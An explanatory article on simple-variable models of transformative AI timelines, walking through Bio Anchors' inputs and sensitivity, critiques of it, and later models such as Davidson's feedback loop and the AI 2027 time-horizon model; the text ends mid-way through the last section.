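# Simple-variable models of transformative AI timelines and the record of earlier futurist forecasts

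## What a timeline model is and what is in dispute

An AI timeline model uses assumptions about computing power, research progress or measured ability to estimate a date, or a spread of dates, at which AI will reach some stated level. Such forecasts influence funding decisions. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), one of its leaders, put the chance of world-changing AI within twenty years at 10% or more and wrote that the cause would have ranked lower without that belief. He had no formal model, but forecasters have since built several, some with dozens of inputs. People disagree about whether the added detail makes the dates more trustworthy.

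### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

Most of these forecasts are about the arrival of transformative AI, which Karnofsky defined as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than anything the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars produced.

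Karnofsky knew that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed version. AI would count if it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drove such a transition, or if it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would also count if it became the main driver of the transition itself. He called even this version "far from precise". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) addresses the same difficulty by separating several levels of societal change, some of them well short of an industrial revolution.

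Such a definition is hard to model because the industrial revolution has no date, and historians might argue for decades over whether AI had matched it. So models forecast something narrower. Ajeya Cotra's report Bio Anchors, which Karnofsky summarised for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, estimates when somebody could afford to train a brain-sized AI model on the hardest tasks humans do. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working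 without AI.

Because of these substitutions, it takes a further argument to get from a forecast of the Automated Coder to a forecast of a transformed world. The milestone is also defined by a hypothetical preference that no company has to announce, so it could pass without outsiders agreeing on the year.

### What goes into the models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. Because the numbers are large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Growth of 5x a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

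Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains from algorithmic progress. If a lab doubles its training compute while better methods halve the compute required, its effective compute quadruples.

Two further quantities describe what AI can do rather than what goes into making it. The first is the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI can work alone. The tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, which are less messy than most paid work. The second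 quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2x means they get through their work twice as fast.

### The simplest timeline model

Suppose a milestone requires some amount of compute, today's largest training runs use less, and the amount in use grows by a constant factor each year. After *T* years, compute has grown by that factor raised to the power *T*. Setting the result equal to the requirement and taking logarithms gives:

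**years to wait = log(required compute / present compute) / log(yearly growth factor)**

Growth of 4x a year is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6), so a gap of six orders of magnitude takes about 10 years to close. The table varies both inputs.

| Yearly growth | Gap of 5 orders of magnitude | Gap of 6 | Gap of 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2x | 16.6 years | 19.9 years | 23.3 years |
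| 4x | 8.3 years | 10.0 years | 11.6 years |
| 10x | 5.0 years | 6.0 years | 7.0 years |

Errors in the growth rate usually matter more than errors in the requirement. At 4x growth a year, making the requirement ten times higher adds only about 1.7 years, while cutting growth to 2x doubles the wait. The wait depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by the same number of years however far off the milestone is, whereas an error in the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally.

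The word "usually" is needed for two reasons. If the requirement is uncertain by ten orders of magnitude, that uncertainty alone spans nearly 17 years at a growth rate of 4x a year. And if the milestone is close, a wrong growth rate changes the remaining wait only slightly.

The same reasoning applies to time horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that horizons were doubling one to four times a year, and that a tenfold error in the absolute measurements would move arrival dates by only about two years. Uncertainty about the doubling rate matters more. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 160-hour one, roughly a working month, requires a little over seven doublings. That would take more than seven years at one doubling a year, but less than two years at four.

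Forecasters don't know the growth rate of algorithmic progress well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Its best guess is around 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If compute grows 5x a year, a gap of six orders of magnitude in effective compute closes in 6 years with algorithmic progress of 2x a year, 3.5 years with 10x, and 2.5 years with 50x.

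Forecasters use models nearly this simple. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published one with three inputs: present coding uplift, the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and a doubling time. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means no speedup. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were 2x now, 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling every five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a forecast of spring 2028. Raising the threshold to 32x adds between three and four months. Shortening the doubling time to 3.6 months, which is closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff imply, subtracts about six months.

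The wait depends heavily on present uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and starting from there lengthens the wait to nearly four years. The model extrapolates the excess over 1x, which is 25 times larger at 2x (1) than at 1.04x (0.04), so the two starting points are further apart than they look.

Larger models relax the assumption of constant growth. They may allow for investment slowing down, or for AI speeding up the research that improves AI, which can make growth superexponential, with ever shorter doubling times. They also replace single numbers with probability distributions and run the calculation many times to produce a spread of dates.

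The number of parameters in a model can differ from the number that substantially affect its forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Project's full model uses 33. But a model with 33 parameters can still be a simple-variable model if two or three of them determine the date and the rest barely change it. A sensitivity analysis can test this by changing one input at a time and recording how far the output shifts.

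### How to judge a forecast

The obvious measure is the hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. It means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were, because anyone can score well by making easy ones. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reviewed old technology forecasts and had graders rate each one's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). He still found no clear benchmark for a good score.

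Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. Someone who is right 45% of the time on hard questions may be doing rather well, unless they claimed to be 90% sure. Karnofsky distinguishes inaccuracy from overconfidence, and thinks that past futurists were often overconfident but not useless. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, so a single date for transformative AI can't show whether its author was well calibrated.

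How much a timing error matters depends on how far ahead the forecast was made. If something forecast for 2029 happens in 2031, the forecast is strictly a miss, but two years is a much smaller error for a forecast made in 2005 than for one made in 2028. One way to handle this is to compare the forecast pace of progress with the actual pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%, which suggests the scenario was too fast, but not wildly so.

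A forecast can also come true for the wrong reason. If a model predicts a capability for 2026 because training compute will keep growing, but the capability arrives on time because developers found better data, the correct prediction is no reason to trust the model's next forecast more. Something similar may already have happened. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it suspects that better data accounts for much of what forecasters had credited to better algorithms.

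All of these tests need an outcome, and a forecast for 2035 doesn't have one yet. Until then, critics and defenders can check only its inputs and what it implied for the years in between. For example, they can check whether compute grew at the assumed rate and whether today's AI matches what the model predicted.

The AI Futures Project's model faced such a check in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI itself had sped up progress by 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speedup that large by then at under 4%. They concluded that something in the model was wrong and moved their forecasts earlier without waiting for the milestone. However, METR's estimate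 was uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

Intermediate checks can correct a model's growth rate, but they provide very little evidence about its threshold, such as whether the milestone needs a thousand or a million times more compute. Two models with the same growth rate but different thresholds predict the same compute every year until compute reaches the lower threshold.

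### The dispute

Critics of Bio Anchors say that, despite its length, the model depends on a few simple variables. The most important is how much computing power a dollar will buy decades from now, and they consider the model's estimate a guess made without deep knowledge of chip design. They argue that the detailed modeling makes this guess look better founded than it is, whereas someone who simply stated a hunch would at least be open about where the number came from. They add that failed futurists worked in much the same way, by picking a trend, extending it with confidence and predicting large social changes from the result.

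Karnofsky responded to the general form of this worry in 2022. He had commissioned a review of old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their fiction rather than their foresight. He judged their overall record acceptable, though Heinlein's was weak. He argued that forecasts of transformative AI should do better, because the writers had made casual remarks with no probabilities and little reasoning, while the AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers, reports that took thousands of hours, and authors who have practised calibration. Even if the AI forecasts do no better, he thought, a fair chance of their being right is enough reason to take the prospect seriously.

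That last step supports paying attention to AI, but it doesn't support 2036 over 2055, which is the kind of distinction the models are meant to make. The thousands of hours are evidence of effort, but not necessarily of accuracy. Karnofsky himself complained in 2016 that respondents to the surveys then available seemed to be answering off the cuff.

The critics' case is also incomplete. Bio Anchors already assigns uncertainty to its main inputs, as Karnofsky points out, so critics need to show that the ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place, not just that an input is uncertain. Relying on a few variables also doesn't make a forecast bad if those are the variables that matter and somebody has measured them well.

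Evidence can help answer three questions in this dispute. Do the timeline models reduce to a few variables, and if so, which? Does their method differ from that of past technology forecasters in ways that should make it more accurate? Which approaches to forecasting have proved reliable when someone later checked the results?

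## How Bio Anchors works and which inputs decide its date

Bio Anchors, the model in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimates when somebody could afford to train one "transformative model", an AI whose copies would together count as transformative. It extends the simple model above, in which the wait depends on a compute gap and a growth rate. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the single compute requirement with a very wide probability distribution built from six comparisons with biology, and split the growth rate into forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She called the report a draft and warned in the post releasing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs.

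### From the brain to a training requirement

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to estimate how large a transformative model would have to be. Scott Alexander explains the arithmetic in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to about one arithmetic operation (FLOP), so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This estimate comes from the Open Philanthropy analyst Joe Carlsmith, who thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Cotra multiplied his estimate by ten, to 10¹⁶, because AI systems may use computation less efficiently than brains do.

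That is the cost of running the model, and training it costs far more. Cotra estimated the training cost with a formula:

**training compute = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much data as a person would in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, with K and α fitted to earlier machine-learning results. Neural networks in 2020 performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input, and Bio Anchors assumes that a model working at human speed would do this between 0.1 and 10 times a second. From those ranges, it settles on about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

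H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience a model has to go through before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. That might be a second for a slot machine and ten years for starting a company. It differs from METR's similarly named time horizon, which measures the tasks that a finished AI can complete. An AI that had learned only from short examples might still manage long tasks.

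The horizon length, H, is hard to estimate mainly because it is unclear whether training on short horizons would be enough to produce a transformative model. Cotra thought that models trained this way could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service and routine coding. But she suspected that a transformative model would need to be good at learning new skills, and that it might have to practise this over months or years at a time. She found every value of H from one second to several years plausible, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

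Alexander simplifies the formula to roughly H × 10³⁰ FLOP, with H in seconds. A horizon of eight hours, or about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, requires about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The requirement is more sensitive to the brain estimate, F, than this simplified formula shows, because Cotra derived P from F. With α at about 0.8, training compute grows as F to the power 1.8, so if F is ten times too low, the requirement is about 60 times too low.

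Three of the six anchors use this calculation with different horizons, and the rest are based on other quantities from biology. The table gives the medians from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, along with Cotra's weights.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain between birth and adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
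| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes a person to grow up, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this by about three orders of magnitude, and a further adjustment, described below, raised it again. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds. She admitted she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.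 The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed but has only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains.

Cotra then reduced the probability at the low end of every distribution. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million. She reasoned that if that were enough compute for a transformative model, some company would have built one already. She set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and applied a discount above that level, which shrank to nothing at 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

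The weights add up to 90% because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that the requirement exceeds even the evolution anchor. She said she could see a case for reserving 25% but not 50%. She treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default and thought it about 80% likely that it or something that needed less compute would work, though she could imagine a reasonable person saying a third. She described such judgments as "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

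### From a requirement to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, although halving had recently taken three or four years, because she had heard good things about the next generation of chips. She assumed the improvement would level off after about six more orders of magnitude, or 50 years at that pace. She projected that a training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until one run cost 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of American GDP at its height.

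Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress had the least research behind it. A study by Hernandez and Brown had found that image classifiers in 2019 needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving every two to three years, which later proved much too slow, and set a limit on the total gain that varied by anchor. She argued for a slower rate because nobody has built a transformative model, so researchers can't tune their methods to it as they can to a narrow benchmark. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander's 2026 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, quotes her as saying that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

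The model combines all this year by year. Let B(t) be the compute that the largest project can buy in year *t*, which is FLOP per dollar times dollars. Let Gᵢ(t) be the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the requirement for anchor *i* by then, Cᵢ the requirement with 2020 methods, and wᵢ the anchor's weight. Then:

**P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Cᵢ ≤ B(t) × Gᵢ(t))**

For each anchor, the model calculates the share of the distribution within reach in a given year, then takes the weighted sum of these shares. Epoch AI reports the resulting probability of transformative AI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. In his summary for lay readers, Karnofsky gave rounder figures of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

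Strictly speaking, these are probabilities that enough compute will be affordable. Cotra thought they overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because regulation or a lack of data could delay a project that had the money. She thought they understated it late in the century, because by then somebody would probably have found another way to build it. She still used the curve as a rough central estimate.

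### Which inputs move the date

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each input matters. It uses only the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and assumes that better algorithms halve this requirement every 2.5 years from 2025. A $1 billion run in 2025 buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves a gap of almost eight orders of magnitude. Hardware, spending and algorithms together narrow the gap by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year until spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, and by 0.25 a year after that. The gap closes in 2047, close to the full model's median. The table below changes one input at a time. The calculation ignores Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, so the late dates in the table are probably too early.

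| Input changed | Year the gap closes |
|---|---:|
| None | 2047 |
| Compute price halves every 3.5 years instead of 2.5 | 2050 |
| Spending stops at 0.1% of GDP instead of 1% | 2051 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months | 2041 |
| Requirement at the short-horizon median, 10³² | 2039 |
| Requirement at the long-horizon median, 10³⁷ | 2057 |
| F is ten times larger | 2054 |
| Hardware stops improving in 2025 | 2066 |

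Modest changes to prices or spending shift the date by three or four years. Moving from the short-horizon median to the long-horizon one shifts it by 18 years, so Cotra had good reason to worry about H. The size of that shift depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved 3x a year, which is nearer to later measurements, it would be only about seven years, because faster growth takes less time to cover each order of magnitude.

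Alexander reported in 2026 that deleting every anchor except the medium-horizon one would barely change the model's estimates. He concluded that the oddest parts of the report, such as the nematodes, hadn't done much harm. That seems right, but the deletion is a weak test of the compute requirement as a whole. The medium-horizon anchor sits near the middle of the distribution, with anchors that require less compute on one side and anchors that require more on the other, so deleting both sides leaves the middle where it was. If the middle is off by two or three orders of magnitude, the date moves by most of a decade at Cotra's growth rates.

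His 2022 experiment has a similar weakness. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor none, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, slowed the fall in compute prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he called not much of a change. But some of those changes pull the date earlier and others push it later, so their effects can offset each other, and this wasn't a proper sensitivity analysis.

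Alexander also noticed that four of the six anchors, including some very strange ones, gave dates within twenty years of 2050, and he wondered whether the agreement meant anything. Part of the agreement arises because all six anchors use the same forecasts of prices and spending. At those growth rates, each tenfold increase in required compute delays the date by only about three or four years, so requirements that differ by a factor of a thousand give dates about a decade apart. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the shared growth forecast is correct.

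### Is the result just an assumption about hardware?

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the whole model reduced to one assumption, which Alexander summarizes as Moore's law continuing indefinitely. Moore's law is the long-running trend for chips to hold ever more transistors, and forecasters use the name loosely for the falling price of compute. If the trend continues long enough, developers will have enough compute for anything, including a replay of animal evolution, and it hardly matters which anchor is right.

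Critics have tested how much the hardware assumptions matter by running the model at two extremes. The probability of transformative AI by 2100 is 34% with no further hardware improvement and 88% with unlimited free compute. The second figure is close to 90%, the total weight Cotra places on her six anchors. Her own estimate is a little under 80%, much closer to the second figure than the first, so her forecast for 2100 is almost what it would be if compute were free.

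If hardware improves by six orders of magnitude from its 2025 level, a dollar will buy about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. At 3% growth, 1% of American GDP in 2075 would be about $1 trillion, enough for 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the medium-horizon median even without better algorithms. With 2025 hardware, the same trillion dollars would buy 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 250 times less than even the short-horizon median, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

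So nostalgebraist's argument works well against the figure for 2100 but is weaker against the median. In the simplified calculation, hardware has to improve by only a factor of about 400 for the gap to close in 2047, and a slower price decline delays this by three years. The date would move by decades only if hardware more or less stopped improving. Chips do face physical limits, so this isn't absurd, but it is a much stronger claim than that Cotra's halving time is uncertain.

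Alexander wrote that he never quite understood the objection, since a forecast also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth, and the model is still useful for turning its assumptions into a date. The meteor comparison is too generous to the model, because a slowdown in chip progress is a realistic possibility. But he is right that no one can work out from "compute will keep getting cheaper" alone whether to expect 2035 or 2065.

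Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander concluded in 2026 that algorithmic progress was the input that mattered most. He thought nostalgebraist was right that an elaborate model could depend on one or two loosely estimated numbers, but had picked the wrong number as the main example.

### Single values where ranges were needed

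Cotra gave the compute requirement a distribution covering many orders of magnitude, but used single fixed values for the halving times for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. This helps to explain how an error in one of those values could affect the forecast so much. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who argued that both should have been distributions that change over time, and that the model was probably overconfident without them. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

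In the stripped-down calculation, a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms gives 2047. If the true halving time could be anything from one to five years, the date could fall anywhere from 2039 to 2053, even before accounting for uncertainty about the requirement. A model that fixes the halving time at 2.5 years omits this spread. The omission affects both ends of the forecast, but the early end matters more in practice. Alexander estimates that Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

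Cotra supplied a spreadsheet in which readers could change the rates, along with aggressive and conservative versions of her forecast. Readers can use these to see how the forecast would change if one of her rates were wrong, but not how likely such an error is. Her headline probabilities don't account for that uncertainty.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* seems to make the opposite complaint. It praises the report as a big step towards modelling what drives AI progress, but notes that the distribution for required compute covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. The commenter doubts that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty about timelines by much. The two criticisms are compatible because Cotra allowed for a great deal of uncertainty about how much compute is required but left out her uncertainty about the growth rates, which usually matter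 more.

### Yudkowsky's objections and the reply about bounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk who expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did, rejected the anchors themselves, so better distributions wouldn't have satisfied him. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody infers that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that this comparison is silly because they know something about how neurons and chips use energy. Brains and AI systems also use computation in very different ways, and he thought the compute comparison looks more sensible only because people know so little about either side of it.

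This objection applies more strongly to some anchors than to others. Counting the operations in a childhood or in the history of life assumes that brains, or evolution, use computation much as an AI developer would. The three neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, use the brain only to estimate the model's size, and base the amount of training data on experience with machine learning. But they still depend heavily on that size estimate, because the computation required grows with nearly the square of model size, as larger models also need more data.

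As a rough check, Cotra noted that her framework implied AI models in 2020 should be clearly less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw no obvious conflict with the facts. But it's hard to know what would have counted as a conflict. Alexander asked how anyone would compare a StarCraft program with a honeybee, since neither can attempt what the other does.

Yudkowsky's other objection concerns paradigm shifts, in which researchers abandon one way of building AI for another. Cotra treated better algorithms as steadily reducing the compute needed for a fixed task. Yudkowsky expected the builders of human-level AI to use a method that consumes compute quite differently, so her numbers for parameters and training examples might not describe it at all. He proposed a backtest using AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. If algorithms only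 halve the compute needed every two or three years, then researchers using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to reach professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, which he didn't think anyone believed.

In the discussion below the essay, Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on compute. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the research workforce had grown by only a few, and that researchers often find new methods because they have more compute to experiment with. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let an old-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested in reply that each algorithm has a range within which extra compute helps, and that returns fall off sharply beyond it. On this view, new algorithms matter mainly because they extend the range, and performance can keep rising fairly smoothly with compute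 as long as researchers keep finding new algorithms.

Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, cited evidence from chess. Winning the 1995 computer championship with modern software would take about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware matters more by that measure. But software looks far more important if the target is the level of computer chess in 2015, because no practical amount of compute would bring the old programs up to that level.

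The chess result exposes a weakness in Bio Anchors. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute was needed to match a result from 2012, whereas Cotra needed to know how fast the compute requirement was falling for something no existing method could do. That requirement can fall enormously even when the compute needed to match an old result falls only a little. Their study was therefore likely to understate progress on a transformative model, yet Cotra adjusted its rate of progress downward. Yudkowsky's backtest shows that this kind of study may not find a steady rate of progress, but not that no such rate exists.

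Yudkowsky also thought that the error led the report to overestimate the compute needed. In his essay, an imaginary defender of the report objects that a new paradigm might need more compute, just as deep learning needed more than earlier forecasters had expected. Yudkowsky replies that new methods tend to move from blind search, as in evolution, towards something more like a child's learning, which needs far less compute. As of early 2026, Alexander saw no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted, but thought that Yudkowsky's preference for dates before 2050 had held up well.

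Karnofsky answered that the critique mostly missed the report's purpose, which he saw as bounding the date rather than pinpointing it. Training a brain-sized model by trial and error is crude and expensive, so by the time somebody can afford it, somebody may well have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. A new paradigm would bring the date forward without making the bound wrong. He added on his blog, Cold Takes, that even the extreme amounts of compute in the long-horizon and evolution anchors will probably become affordable this century if current trends continue.

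Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of a soft upper bound and didn't accept it. Such a bound assumes that the compute-heavy method would work. He suspected that a model with exactly GPT-3's architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would be only a little better than GPT-3. Later models make this look too pessimistic, but developers also changed how they trained them, so nobody has run quite the experiment he described.

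The bounding argument is a good answer to the charge that Cotra ignored other routes to transformative AI, but it supports only a claim such as "probably this century". That claim depends more than any other on hardware continuing to improve, as the fall to 34% shows. The argument doesn't support a median of 2052 over one of 2035, since an upper bound is equally consistent with both. Cotra saw reasons to read her curve as an upper bound and reasons to read it as a lower one, and compromised by treating it as a central estimate, as most readers have.

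### Does a guessed input make the model worthless?

Critics of Bio Anchors often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that only a few inputs matter, that nobody knows those inputs well, and that the model is therefore useless.

It is largely true that only a few inputs matter, but which ones matter depends on the output. For the probability of transformative AI by 2100, the future of hardware outweighs everything else. For the median date, algorithmic progress and the effective horizon matter more than any plausible change in hardware prices, and the exotic anchors matter very little. Having few important inputs is not in itself a defect, since the same is true of a model of a falling stone.

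Cotra largely agreed that the inputs were poorly known, and said so about horizon length and algorithmic progress. She based her hardware forecast partly on favourable reports about chips that weren't yet in use. Her critics were right that her headline probabilities didn't reflect all of this uncertainty.

The claim of uselessness doesn't follow from the other two, and neither does the critics' inference that a plain guess would deserve more trust. Suppose two people have the same hunch about future hardware. One simply announces 2050, and the other enters the hunch into Cotra's spreadsheet and reports the result. The second date rests on no better information about hardware, but it is at least consistent with what that person believes about spending and algorithms. Readers can also find and correct a faulty input, which they can't do with a bare date. Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn could identify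 the forecast of algorithmic progress as suspect because Cotra had written it down with its source, and Alexander reports that replacing that one number brings Bio Anchors' forecast close to those of 2026.

One reader who commented on *Draft report on AI timelines* made an extreme version of this defence, arguing that the framework assumes almost nothing. Anyone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can enter a distribution that reflects it, so the commenter thought everyone should derive their timelines from some variation on the model. This flexibility makes the framework very hard to refute, but it also means the framework deserves little credit for any particular date, because the date comes from whoever chose the inputs.

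The critics' inference is sounder as a warning about readers, who would be mistaken to trust a 169-page report more than a hunch merely because of its length. A model can be worse than a guess in two situations. In the first, its author adjusts the poorly constrained inputs, perhaps without noticing, until the answer looks respectable. Yudkowsky suspected this of Bio Anchors because its median fell about thirty years ahead, as many earlier forecasts of AI had. Cotra made enough judgment calls for this to be possible, but nobody has shown that she chose them with the date in mind. In the second, the model's range is narrower than an honest guesser's would have been. The critics have a stronger case here, because somebody with no model might well have given more than a 10% chance to the early 2030s.

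## Later timeline models and their simplified versions

In Bio Anchors, algorithms improve at a rate Cotra fixed in advance, regardless of how capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson, then her colleague at Open Philanthropy, dropped this assumption in his 2023 Full Takeoff Model. If AI can do part of the work of AI research, the research goes faster and produces AI that can do more of it. Most later models include some version of this feedback loop. They differ more in how they determine the level of AI required for the milestone.

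### Davidson's feedback loop

Like Cotra, Davidson estimated the compute requirement by comparison with the brain. He also divided the development of AI software and hardware into many tasks. His new input was the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of those tasks and AI that can do all of them. AI passes quickly from useful assistant to complete replacement if the gap is narrow, but takes years if it is wide.

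The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) outlines the rest of the loop. How much research gets done depends on the share of tasks that AI can do and on the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. This research raises software efficiency, and the model assumes that each improvement takes more effort than the last. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do next.

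With Davidson's settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, in about 2040. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than he assumed, and newer figures move the date to around 2030. The ten-year shift therefore came from growth rates, which Bio Anchors already included, rather than from the loop he added. Epoch AI's later model GATE has a similar structure but also includes the wider economy, where growth feeds back into AI development. Its median settings give 2034.

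### The AI 2027 timeline model

With METR's time horizons, forecasters could avoid the comparison with brains by extending the trend in task length until it reached a length that seemed sufficient for a given milestone. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic did this in the timeline model they published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Their milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

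The simpler of their two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland thought 10 years. They gave 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 45% to steady exponential growth, and 10% to slower growth. The model then speeds up progress to account for AI's help with research, and adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.

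If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then:

**months for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a**

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ approaches zero, so the total cannot exceed T/a. If T is 4.5 and a is 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how this changes the forecast before any speedup from AI research, with a month counted as 167 working hours.

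| Present horizon | Required horizon | Wait with steady doublings | Wait with each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

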